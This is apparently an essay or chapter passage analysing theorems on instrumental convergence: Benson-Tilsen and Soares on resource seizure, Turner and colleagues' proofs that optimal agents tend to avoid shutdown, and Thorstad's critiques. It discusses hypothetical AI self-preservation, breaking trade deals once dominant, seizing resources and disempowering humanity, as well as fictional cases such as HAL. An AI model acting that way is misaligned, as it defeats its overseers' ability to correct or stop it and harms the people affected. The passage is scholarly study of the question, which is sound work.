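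If the people's region offers a surplus the agent can use, and taking it causes the agent no lasting loss, the conclusion follows almost by arithmetic. Nearly all the doubt about a real case is about whether that premise holds. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about what machines will do, but it identifies facts for an optimist and a pessimist to argue about, such as how many resources extraction would use up and how much the agent wants.

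Benson-Tilsen and Soares also claim in their conclusion that their results support self-preservation, but the theorems don't show this. The agent stands outside the world it acts on, so nothing in the basic model can switch it off, and the theorems don't support Russell's example of the coffee robot. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could add a rule under which the agent loses all useful actions if certain regions enter certain states, but they call such devices ad hoc.

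### When people can resist or trade

Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall had earlier argued that powerful machines would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent will trade, but only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

Suppose the people offer the agent 1 unit of energy to stay away from the mine. Seizing the mine brings in 2, so an agent with time for only one action seizes it. With time for two, it takes the payment and then seizes the mine anyway, unless the people can prevent it. If they post guards, so that running the mine takes 3 units and returns 2, the agent accepts the offer, keeps to it and makes 4 paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Waser's view is reasonable as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. It fails if the machine gains what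 Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", which here would mean that it could take far more than it could get by trade, and people couldn't stop it.

The formal theorem doesn't distinguish between buying resources and looting them. It shows that the agent takes some action in the region that yields new resources, and buying ore from the inhabitants is one such action. The model doesn't represent consent or property, so whether the agent buys or loots depends entirely on which actions are available and how many resources each one uses.

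The model also represents resistance only in part. Guards can make the mine unprofitable, and the people can destroy whatever the agent sends into their region, but they can't leave it to attack the paperclip factory, because a region's state depends only on what the agent does there. This rules out the retaliation that Zador thought would deter a robot from attacking people. The model treats other agents as part of the environment, which is a fair simplification if the agent can predict what they will do, but a poor one if they are rivals of similar strength planning against it at the same time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave that kind of competition to future work. Tarsney expects the future to look more like such competition if no single system dominates, because then even the most powerful agents can't hope for complete control, and trying to get it usually carries great risks.

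## Turner and colleagues: why most rewards favour keeping options open

Nothing in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can switch the agent off. In the model that Turner and colleagues presented in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, shutdown is one of the states the agent can enter, and there are no resources. Turner and colleagues asked what optimal behaviour tends to look like when we know how the world works but not which reward function the agent has. They proved that in many worlds most reward functions make it best to keep options open, and that very patient agents tend to avoid the shutdown state. The proof is short, and most of the effort goes into defining "power" and "most".

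### A building with eight states

The paper's main example is a small map of eight states. We can picture it as a robot in a building, with letters in place of the original symbols. From Start, the robot can switch itself off or go to the left or right hall. The left hall opens onto rooms A and B. The robot can stay in A indefinitely, but from B it must go to A on the next step. The right hall opens onto rooms C and D, and the robot can stay in either or move between them. It can't return to Start from either side, and it can't leave Off.

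The right side looks better because the robot can do everything there that it can do on the left, and can also settle in the second room. To make this precise, Turner and colleagues describe options by their visit distributions. A visit distribution records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state:

f(γ) = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

Here e(s) is a list with a 1 in the place for state s and 0 everywhere else. (If chance affects where the robot goes, each term is an expected value.) At γ = 0.5, a robot that starts in A and stays there has a visit distribution of 2 for A and 0 for the rest. A robot that starts in A and shuttles between A and B has 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B. To get a policy's total discounted reward, we multiply each entry by that state's reward and add the results, so the visit distribution contains everything about the policy that affects this total.

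The set of visit distributions available from a state is therefore a full list of the robot's options there. Off has one option. Room A has two: staying, and shuttling between A and B. Room D has three: staying, moving to C for good, and shuttling between C and D. Shuttling between C and D is never better than settling in whichever has the higher reward, so it is "dominated" in the paper's terms, and dominated options mostly don't count in the theorems. Shuttling between A and B isn't dominated, because if only B has a reward, shuttling is the best the robot can do on that side.

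### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is one of several views among philosophers. They measure it by averaging, over many reward functions, how well an optimal agent would do from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The weights on later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor at the front turns the total into an average per step.

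Averaging over reward functions requires a probability distribution over them. Suppose each state's reward in the building is drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. A robot in Off receives the same reward forever, and the mean of one draw is 1/2, so Off has POWER 1/2. A robot in D can receive the better of two draws forever, and the mean of the larger of two draws is 2/3, so D has POWER 2/3. Neither figure depends on the discount rate.

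Room A is more awkward. On the next step, and on every second step after that, the robot can have the better of A and B. On the steps in between it has to be in A. The average works out as

POWER(A, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1. For an impatient robot, A is nearly as good as D, because the next step matters most and the robot can spend it in B. For a patient robot, it matters more that it can't stay in B.

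One action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Because the definition only compares actions, an action can count as power-seeking even if it leaves the agent with hardly any power. For example, a robot that locks itself in a cupboard with two shelves to stand on seeks POWER compared with one that shuts down.

The numbers also depend on which goals go into the average. If every goal in the distribution rewards Off and nothing else, Off has the highest POWER possible. Turner and colleagues point this out, and it looks like a serious problem, since a sceptic could say they chose even draws to get the ranking they wanted. They need a way to say that D has more POWER than Off without relying on one particular distribution.

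### Orbits and "most"

A reward function's orbit is the set of all functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states. For example, a function that puts 1 on Off and 0 on the other seven states has an orbit of eight functions, because the 1 could go on any state. Rearranging the states in the same way gives the orbit of a distribution over reward functions.

Now let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two states, or the probabilities that two actions are optimal. Then f₁ is at least f₂ "for most distributions" if, in every orbit,

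(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂)

Ties count for neither side. A single reward function can be treated as a distribution that gives it probability 1, so the definition also covers individual reward functions.

The condition has to hold in every orbit, so a sceptic can't avoid it by starting from an unusual reward function. If somebody proposes a function that makes shutdown attractive, the definition requires comparing it with all its rearrangements. But each rearrangement counts once, however strange a goal it would be for a real machine. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to occur in practice.

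### The proof by swapping

If we swap the labels A and D, B and C, and those of the two halls, staying in A becomes staying in D, and shuttling between A and B becomes shuttling between D and C. Every option on the left becomes an option on the right, so the right side contains a relabelled copy of the left.

Suppose a reward function makes left better than right, and we swap its rewards in the same way. The robot can now earn on the right whatever it could previously earn on the left. On the left, it can now earn at most what it could previously earn on the right, so right is better under the swapped function. For example, if A and B each carry a reward of 1 and all other states carry 0, a robot in A earns 1 at every step and a robot in D earns nothing. After the swap, the robot in D earns 1 at every step and the robot in A earns nothing.

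So every reward function in the orbit that favours left has a partner that favours right. No two of these functions share a partner, because swapping the rewards a second time restores the original function. At least as many functions in the orbit therefore favour right as favour left.

The matching doesn't work in the other direction. If C has a reward of 1, B has 0.6 and every other state has 0, a patient robot should go right and stay in C. After the swap, B has 1 and C has 0.6. Going right is still better, because the robot can earn 0.6 per step in C but only 0.5 per step by moving back and forth between A and B. Right is the better choice under both reward functions, and pairs like this can make it the better choice under more reward functions than left.

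Right's lead over left can be small or zero. Suppose a robot cares only about its long-run average reward, and a single state has a reward of 1. Left is best if that state is A or B, right is best if it is C or D, and the two tie in the other four cases. Adding a reward of 0.6 on a second state gives 56 arrangements. Right alone is best in 22, left alone is best in 17, and they tie in the other 17. Both results satisfy the definition of "most", which may surprise readers who take the word in its everyday sense.

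The same argument applies to the POWER of states. If the options at one state include a copy of every undominated option at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under most distributions. This puts D above A, A above Off, and D above Off. Turner and colleagues add that these comparisons hold only between pairs of states. The distributions under which Off ranks below A needn't be the same ones under which A ranks below D, so the argument doesn't prove that the whole ranking holds under most distributions.

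### Comparing two actions

Proposition 6.9 applies the argument to a choice between two actions, such as going left and going right. Suppose the options after going right contain a copy of the options after going left. If the agent can't return to the starting state after going left, then going right gives it at least as much POWER for most distributions. Going right is optimal at least as often under a separate condition, that the agent can enter the states on either side only by taking one of these two actions or an action with identical effects. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. If going right also gives the agent an undominated option that isn't in the copy, going right must be strictly favoured in at least some orbits.

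Turner gave an example on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk hosted by Daniel Filan. Before going shopping, you can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to say that you hate them. The insult rules out the lift but nothing else, so asking for the lift leaves you with more options. In a similar example from the paper, a robot crosses a room with a vase in it. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, since the robot can break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one.

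The vase is a useful case because most people would welcome that behaviour, and a film about a machine that wants control wouldn't lead anyone to expect it. The proposition is about leaving options open, and whether this is good or bad for anybody else depends on what the options are.

But the copy has to be exact, which is hard to achieve. Proposition 6.9 doesn't even cover shutdown in the eight-state building. The robot reaches Off in one step and stays there, but on the right it must pass through a hall before it can settle anywhere, so no option on the right matches switching off. At moderate discount rates, this can make switching off optimal more often than going right. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the eight rewards are 0, 0.9 and six 1s. Switching off is optimal and going right isn't in 14 of the 56 arrangements, while the reverse is true in only 12, because going right requires a good reward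 in the hall as well as in a room. Staying on by either route is still optimal when switching off isn't in 14 arrangements, and the reverse is true in only 4, though Proposition 6.9 doesn't guarantee this.

### Why patient agents avoid shutdown

For a general result about shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, which they treat as the case γ = 1. The halls no longer matter, because the robot passes through them only once. The average depends instead on the share of time the robot spends in each state in the long run, called the "recurrent state distribution". Staying in Off produces one such distribution, and shuttling between A and B produces another.

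Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these patterns, all reachable from the agent's current state. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, and no remaining undominated pattern shares states with either set, then for most distributions the set containing the copy is at least as likely as the other to include an optimal pattern. How the agent reaches a pattern doesn't matter, so the theorem applies much more widely than Proposition 6.9.

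Corollary 6.14 covers shutdown. It concerns an agent that can reach at least two states in which it could stay forever. For most distributions, an optimal pattern is at least as likely to lie outside any given one of these states as in it. If there are three or more such states, the reverse claim is false. Off is one of these states, and the robot can never leave it, so a robot whose best pattern lies elsewhere has to avoid entering Off.

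We can check this by counting. If we remove room B, the robot has four places to rest (Off, A, C and D). We can assign four different rewards to them in 24 ways, and a patient robot heads for whichever place has the highest reward. Off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24, so staying on is best in the other 18. With a thousand resting places, Off would have the highest reward in one of every thousand arrangements.

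But in this count, A also has the highest reward in 6 arrangements, and so do C and D. Off loses to the other three places combined but does as well as any one of them. Turner and colleagues discuss a robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room. The same corollary implies that such robots tend not to idle in that particular spot. They may still pass through it, whereas a robot that enters Off can't leave.

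The robot tends to avoid shutdown in the same way that most passengers at a large airport aren't flying to Luxembourg, although hardly any of them have anything against it. The corollary doesn't assume that the robot has a task, only that shutdown is one of a range of possible endings. In the stories, the explanation is a task, which HAL in the film and Russell's coffee robot can't finish if somebody switches them off.

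### Pac-Man

The paper's best-known illustration is Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Suppose Pac-Man will run into a ghost if he goes left. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules of movement but discard its score, and consider every way of assigning rewards to the game's states. When Pac-Man dies, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final position, so going left leads to only one such state. Going in other directions leaves thousands of long-run patterns available, including later deaths and endless loops around the maze. Corollary 6.14 implies that average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions don't resemble the real score.

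Turner described the swap behind this on the AXRP podcast. If a goal gives its highest reward to dying now, swapping that reward with the one for dying on level 53 produces a goal for which Pac-Man should survive for a long time. There are many later endings to swap with, and only one immediate death.

Filan then asked what would happen if the final screen said only "game over", without showing the board or the score. Every death would lead to the same state, so surviving wouldn't give an agent a wider choice of final screens. Turner replied that average-optimal policies wouldn't necessarily tend towards either living or dying. He agreed with Filan that perfectly patient agents are a poor model in that case, and suggested looking instead at agents that discount the future only slightly.

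This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants the corollary to explain why capable machines would avoid shutdown. Whether the corollary applies to Pac-Man depends on how much detail the modeller puts on the last screen, which shouldn't change what we expect of a capable player. But readers can at least see exactly where the explanation fails, whereas they couldn't tell from a vague statement that "most goals need you alive" that the final screen could matter.

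Randomness causes a similar difficulty. If the ghosts move unpredictably, Pac-Man may be able to guarantee an immediate death but not any particular later ending. His later options become mixtures of outcomes, and none exactly matches the certain death on the left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the symmetry condition hard to meet, and leave environments that are "almost similar" to future work. Turner told Filan he suspected that a tiny change in one transition probability wouldn't destroy the result. That seems likely, but the paper doesn't prove it.

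### Where intuition goes wrong

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies tend to seek it, and an appendix to the paper gives a counterexample. From its starting state, the agent can go north to a state with access to three final places, or north-east to a state with access to only two of those three. With evenly drawn rewards and γ = 1, the northern state has POWER 3/4 and the north-eastern one 2/3. Yet Turner and colleagues calculate that going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and going north-east for two-thirds.

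Turner's example on AXRP shows how an action can increase an agent's power without being optimal for most goals. You can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and waiting one step would upgrade the teleporter to reach that spot too. The upgrade increases your power, but you should skip it unless you want to go to the missing spot. POWER is an average of how well an agent could do across all goals, whereas the count of optimal actions records only which action is best for each goal, however narrow the margin.

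The two measures agree at a fork, where the agent must choose between two separate sets of final options and one contains a copy of the other. They can disagree when reaching the additional options requires a detour. An optimal agent turns down power whenever the detour isn't worth it, which machines in films rarely do. The theory therefore contradicts the intuition from fiction that a capable machine will want control wherever it can get it.

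POWER can also overstate what an agent is able to do. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They give an example with two branches. The left branch leads to two final states, both easy to reach. The right branch leads to three, but only one is easy to reach, because each of the other two requires one particular action out of an astronomical number. A perfect agent has more POWER on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has more choice on the left.

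They therefore define a version of POWER that depends on the policies an agent knows. When rewards are drawn evenly, an agent at the start of this example that has learned nothing acts at random and gets an average reward of 1/2. Once it knows how to reach the three easy places, it averages 3/4, and with full knowledge it averages 5/6. The agent gains power by learning, without moving, which fits Bostrom's claim that better reasoning is useful for many goals.

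The results also depend on attaching rewards to states. Turner explained to Filan that the tendency disappears, at least in worlds without chance, if rewards can depend on the agent's entire history of actions and observations. Suppose a robot has two buttons and presses one at each of three steps. Whichever button it presses first, it can continue in four ways. This is true even if the first press kills it, as long as a dead robot in the model can still "press" buttons to no effect. If each history has its own reward, the robot has as many options after dying as after surviving. The tendency to survive therefore depends partly on treating many different histories as the same outcome.

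According to Turner, some people who already worried about AI risk doubted his model when they heard about the exceptions, because they had thought the claim was true without exception. When Filan asked whether the paper had changed anybody's mind about risk, Turner thought that a handful of people had shifted significantly, though none from complete disbelief to complete belief. The reaction to the exceptions suggests that believers learned something from the formal work, even if they expected its main conclusion.

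### What the theorems assume

All the theorems concern finite MDPs that the agent can observe completely, whereas real machines usually see only part of their surroundings. The theorems also assume that agents follow exactly optimal policies and that the environment has exact symmetries of the right kind. The shutdown corollary further requires the agent to care only about its long-run average reward. POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to show something similar for which actions are optimal.

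Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies, because reinforcement learning research aims to bring learned policies closer to the optimum. This is a reasonable hope, but their proof doesn't cover it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality. In 2023, Turner added a note to his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment".

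The assumption that matters most for real systems is that all rearrangements of a reward function count equally, because engineers don't pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which the count leaves out. They answer that it may still be hard to find members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This may well be true for complicated tasks, but it is a claim about engineering difficulty that the theorems don't establish. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique that names the setup the "Orbital Markov Model", examines what follows if some reward functions are more probable than others.

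In their discussion, Turner and colleagues write that average-optimal agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they physically could. The robot in the eight-state building chooses whether to enter Off, and nobody tries to deactivate it. To model a struggle over an off-switch, one has to add a person who might press it and an action that stops that person. The corollary can cover such a model if the symmetries hold, but it doesn't show how often a real machine would have such an action available, or what else the action would do.

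They also conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their model doesn't represent resources separately, and it includes other agents at most as part of how the world moves from state to state. A robot that settles in room D has more POWER than one in Off, but it hasn't taken anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower others. One also can't simply combine Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem with the shutdown corollary to get a machine that both resists shutdown and strips the Earth, because the two results are about different agents in different models. Turner told Filan that the paper by itself shouldn't be a "significant update" about the risk from real AI systems.

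## Thorstad's objections: from counting goals to predicting agents

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the 2021 theorem doesn't establish a case for AI risk because it counts goals, while such a case needs a prediction about what agents will do and how far they will go. He doesn't dispute the mathematics. He set out this critique in a 2024 working paper, which he revised in June 2026 as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

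### Three claims about power

Bostrom moved from "useful for many goals" to "likely to be pursued by many agents" in a single sentence. Thorstad splits that sentence into two claims and adds a third:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
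- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

An agent with several goals can see that power is useful and still turn it down. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, and he is glad of his salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Very few people try to take over the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

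Tarsney considers agents with scruples of this kind. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the overall tendency to seek power may survive. This argument works only if we really are that ignorant. We aren't in the case of philosophers, since we know a good deal about their willingness to rob banks. Whether the argument applies to AI systems depends on how much we know about the ones people will build.

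Thorstad bases his view that the case for AI risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of that case. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and people will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that building aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. On his account, some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered, and that will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence is supposed to show both that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems will seek power.

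A defender of Carlsmith could answer that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is stronger than his argument needs. Carlsmith claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, and one could be enough. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But the claim that alignment is hard does require power-seeking to follow from a fairly wide range of goals. If most useful goals led an agent to seek only modest power, developers would have plenty of safe goals to choose from.

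### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The 2024 paper lists five challenges and applies them to Benson-Tilsen and Soares as well as to Turner and colleagues. The 2026 paper concentrates on Turner and colleagues and lists three. "Premise shifting" and "threat durability" appear in both. The 2024 paper also complained of "designer neutrality", meaning that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, and of "amorality", meaning that the agents in the models lack moral understanding or motivation. Both complaints feed into a new objection, "the motivational inertness of involution". (An involution here is a rearrangement that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone.)

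The 2026 list omits Thorstad's "wise fool problem". He had argued that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so. He pointed out that reinforcement learning captures only part of human cognition, so it seems a poor model of a superhuman mind. This objection is weak against the use of optimal policies, since an optimal policy describes what an agent does, however complicated the thinking behind it. It works better against attaching a fixed reward to each state and treating shutdown as one state among many.

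The revised paper also addresses an informal argument that developers will deploy many misaligned agents and that these would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires agents that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. He thinks its defenders haven't shown that developers will build such agents.

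### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

Premise shifting means proving one claim when the argument needs another. Turner and colleagues proved a result about shutdown, while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about disempowering people. Thorstad argues that their result best supports the premise that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will probably resist shutdown. That premise would answer someone who says we could always turn such an agent off, but it assumes that the agent has dangerous goals.

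Thorstad considers two arguments that might close the gap. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open would take as many resources as possible, both to have more options and to stop people from closing them off. Following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he replies that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. An agent can also value options without being willing to cause a catastrophe for them. The second argument is that seeking POWER is dangerous in itself. But an agent has more POWER when it is better placed to achieve its goals, and these could include helping humanity or saving the whales.

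In the 2024 paper, Thorstad tests this against three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. Machines could hold illegitimate power over people, people could lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or people could lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Thorstad doubts that the theorems make any of these likely. The eight-state building, for example, contains no people who could be disempowered.

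Thorstad is right about what the 2021 paper proves, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step to taking resources from others. But his reconstruction makes the shutdown corollary sound narrower than it is. The corollary covers most reward functions, whether or not they are dangerous. A defender could therefore start with a robot whose only goal is to make coffee and a person who wants to switch it off. The two are in conflict even though the robot's goal doesn't involve harming anyone.

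Tarsney comes close to this reply when he asks whether gaining power means taking it from others. It doesn't have to if people defer to one another. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it, so seeking power involves disempowering them, at least to some extent.

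How much power an agent seeks matters a great deal, because a robot might protect its off-switch just by locking a door. Thorstad accepts that the argument would succeed if agents saw the full disempowerment of humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown. Whether they would see it that way depends on how hard people tried to switch them off and what short of disempowerment would stop those people. The building example includes neither factor.

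### Dreamland

The threat durability objection is that a danger with an easy fix isn't much of an existential risk. To show that the danger in the 2021 paper might have an easy fix, Thorstad takes the eight-state building and replaces Off with Dreamland, a large network of states that are all harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. Once in Dreamland, the robot can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave.

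Proposition 6.9, the result about comparing two actions, now applies in favour of entering Dreamland. If the robot can also stay where it is, Dreamland needs only three states for this to work. Its entrance matches the right hall, and two more states match rooms C and D. For most reward functions, entering Dreamland is therefore optimal at least as often as going right. The same holds when entering Dreamland is compared with going left.

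(Thorstad also claims that in the original building this proposition ranks both halls above Off at every discount rate. It doesn't, because of the extra step through a hall, which Dreamland's entrance can match. The slip makes the theorem look stronger than it is, so it doesn't help his case.)

In the earlier count for a patient robot, Off was one of four places to rest, alongside rooms A, C and D, and was best in 6 of 24 arrangements. If we replace Off with 97 Dreamland states, there are 100 places to rest, and the best one is in Dreamland in 97 of every 100 arrangements.

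Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues can either accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case we could remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland, or say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. He has "considerable sympathy" for the second answer, but says that to give it, they would have to abandon the style of counting that produced the conclusion about shutdown.

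The result about Dreamland follows from the theorem and so doesn't refute it, but it does show that the theorem's conclusion depends on how the world is divided into states. Filan's question about Pac-Man raised the same difficulty with an opposite example, in which merging every death into one "game over" screen removed the tendency to survive.

Turner and colleagues could reply that a modeller isn't free to divide states at will. Dust can settle on a switched-off robot in many patterns, but the robot can't choose between them, so they add nothing to its options. This reply rules out the crudest way of inflating the count for shutdown, but not Dreamland, where the robot can choose between one sheep and two.

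A better reply is that hardly any goal worth giving a machine would depend on the number of sheep. Suppose rooms A, C and D can have different rewards, but all 97 Dreamland states must share one. There are then 24 ways to assign four different rewards, and Dreamland has the highest in only 6, as Off did. If the three rooms must also share one reward, Dreamland has the higher reward in half the arrangements. So on the same map, Dreamland can have the highest reward in 97%, 25% or 50% of cases, depending on which states can have different rewards. Choosing between these figures requires a view about what agents are likely to care about, which the symmetry of the map can't provide.

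Dreamland is also a doubtful safety measure. A company that wants coffee would scrap any robot that went off to count sheep, and keep training until it had one that stayed out of Dreamland. The robots it deployed would have goals that gave them no reason to enter. But this reply depends on what developers select for, so it also gives up counting all rearrangements equally.

In 2024, Thorstad suggested simpler fixes for the resource-taking agent of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The agent could estimate the probability that people would find an act acceptable, meaning not morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability. In the paperclip example, running the mine yields 5 paperclips and leaving it alone yields 3. If the agent is certain that people would accept leaving the mine alone but sees only a 50% chance that they would accept running it, running it is worth 2.5 and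 the agent leaves it alone. But if the mine yielded 1,000 paperclips, the agent would run it unless that probability was below 0.3%. Thorstad also suggested excluding every act whose probability falls below a fixed threshold, which avoids this problem. Both rules work only if the agent adopts them and estimates the probabilities honestly, and the theorems don't show how hard that would be to arrange.

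### Permuted values and the old lady

Thorstad's remaining objection is to the word "most". In the 2026 paper's example, Off is worth 3 to the robot, rooms A and B are worth 2 each, C and D are worth 1 each, and everywhere else is worth 0. This robot switches itself off. If we swap the values of Off and C, it goes right, and if we swap those of Off and A, it goes left. We learn from these swaps how two other robots would behave, but the original robot still acts on its own values.

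Making the robot uncertain about its rewards gives it no further reason to consider rearrangements, because, as Thorstad pointed out in 2024, its probabilities would already include that uncertainty. The count has to be about other agents that we could easily have built instead. On that reading, we would be lucky to get a robot that seeks shutdown, because slightly different training could have given it one of the many sets of values that favour staying on.

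To show why this doesn't follow, Thorstad imagines that he could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values gives a person who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. Such people may exist, but Thorstad says it is "by more than the grace of God" that he isn't one of them. His upbringing and his capacity to learn about morality made the swapped values unlikely.

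Adding more crimes doesn't change this. Suppose he could also blackmail the lady, valued at −150, or murder her, valued at −500. There are now 24 ways to arrange the four values, and helping has the highest value in only 6. The counts are the same for the patient robot and Off. Nobody would conclude that three passers-by in four are likely to harm the lady, so we can't conclude from the same count alone that three robots in four will avoid shutdown.

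Turner and colleagues offer a partial defence by saying that one might want to reason about future agents whose details are unknown. Treating all rearrangements alike is a natural way to express that ignorance, and Tarsney adopts a similar assumption for the same purpose. But he grants that he has no argument that real agents' goals will be close to random. Those goals might predictably make the agents disinclined to seek power. People choose the training data and the rewards, so we are less ignorant than the assumption implies.

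Thorstad's objection has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version is that the 2021 model contains no training process, so its count of goals can't show which values training will produce. That seems plainly right. Only the ambitious version assumes that training instils good values. In this version, the 2026 paper claims that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude reliably that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

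An agent could reach that conclusion and not care. The 2024 paper separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and the ambitious claim needs both. The claim also conflicts with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, roughly that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Thorstad's own example doesn't settle the matter, because he already knows how his upbringing turned out, while nobody knows how an agent still in training will turn out.

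Thorstad's evidence comes from language models. Russell imagined a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and asked whether it would consider infecting people. It refused, explaining that the point was to save lives without causing needless harm. This counts against the picture of a machine too literal-minded to understand what people mean. It is much weaker evidence about motivation, because its answer had no consequences. Studying which goals agents acquire in training would provide better evidence.

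Even the modest version does little to weaken Russell's coffee argument, because it never relied on rearranged rewards. The patient robot in the three-state example stays on with the rewards its designers chose. People build machines to do work, so staying on will often serve their builders' goals. Thorstad could answer that a well-trained robot would also value obeying a request to shut down, just as he values fairness as well as money. The two sides would then disagree about whether training can give a robot that second value and make it strong enough to outweigh the goal of fetching coffee.

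### Trying the objections on the stories

Thorstad doesn't discuss novels or films, but premise shifting applies to some of them. In the film *2001*, HAL kills to avoid disconnection and shows no interest in ruling the Earth. Anyone who takes the film as a warning about machines conquering humanity has added the conquest. Colossus does take over the world, but it has some ambition of its own. Anyone arguing that a machine would go from protecting itself to dominating the world has to give a reason for that step, which a novelist can leave out.

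The objection about easy fixes also applies to fiction, since Clarke's mission planners could have been less secretive and the makers of Colossus could have kept control of the missiles. The objection about permuted values applies less, because a story doesn't count goals. But a writer who picks one set of values for one machine gives us even less idea than counting goals does of what training would produce.

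Williamson's humanoids pose some difficulty for Thorstad, who expects an agent that cares about people to be reluctant to disempower them. The humanoids disempower people to keep them safe. Thorstad could call them wise fools, able to run a planet but unable to understand what people want from safety. That is a fair answer, and it means an agent needs to value people's freedom as well as their welfare.

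### Who found the hidden premise

Some of these criticisms don't depend on formalisation. A careful reader could have separated Goal Realization from Goal Pursuit using only Bostrom's prose, and premise shifting is as much a problem for informal arguments as for theorems.

The other two objections depend more on the mathematics. Someone who says that "most goals" favour staying on hasn't specified any states to divide or any values to rearrange. Thorstad could construct Dreamland because Turner and colleagues had stated exactly when one set of options contains a copy of another, and the case of the old lady because they had defined "most" by counting rearrangements. The informal argument also relied on some way of counting goals, but nobody could examine it until somebody wrote one down.

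Thorstad draws a similar lesson under the heading "Nothing from nothing". With Gallow's work in mind, he argues that to show that agents will seek power harmfully, one needs substantive assumptions about how they are built, how they learn and what they want. He thinks spelling out those assumptions would improve the argument for AI risk, and that the argument ought to be strong given how much attention it now gets from governments.

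Thorstad's objections don't show that machines will be safe. Tarsney, replying to the 2024 version, describes Thorstad's case as mainly negative, because Thorstad argues that the thesis of convergent power-seeking lacks support but doesn't argue that it is false. Tarsney agrees that no satisfactory general proof existed. His objection that the theorems assume too much is compatible with Thorstad's that they assume too little, because a theorem can make overly specific assumptions about a simplified world and still omit the facts that would connect it to a real one.

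## Turner and Tadepalli: the same tendency without optimal agents

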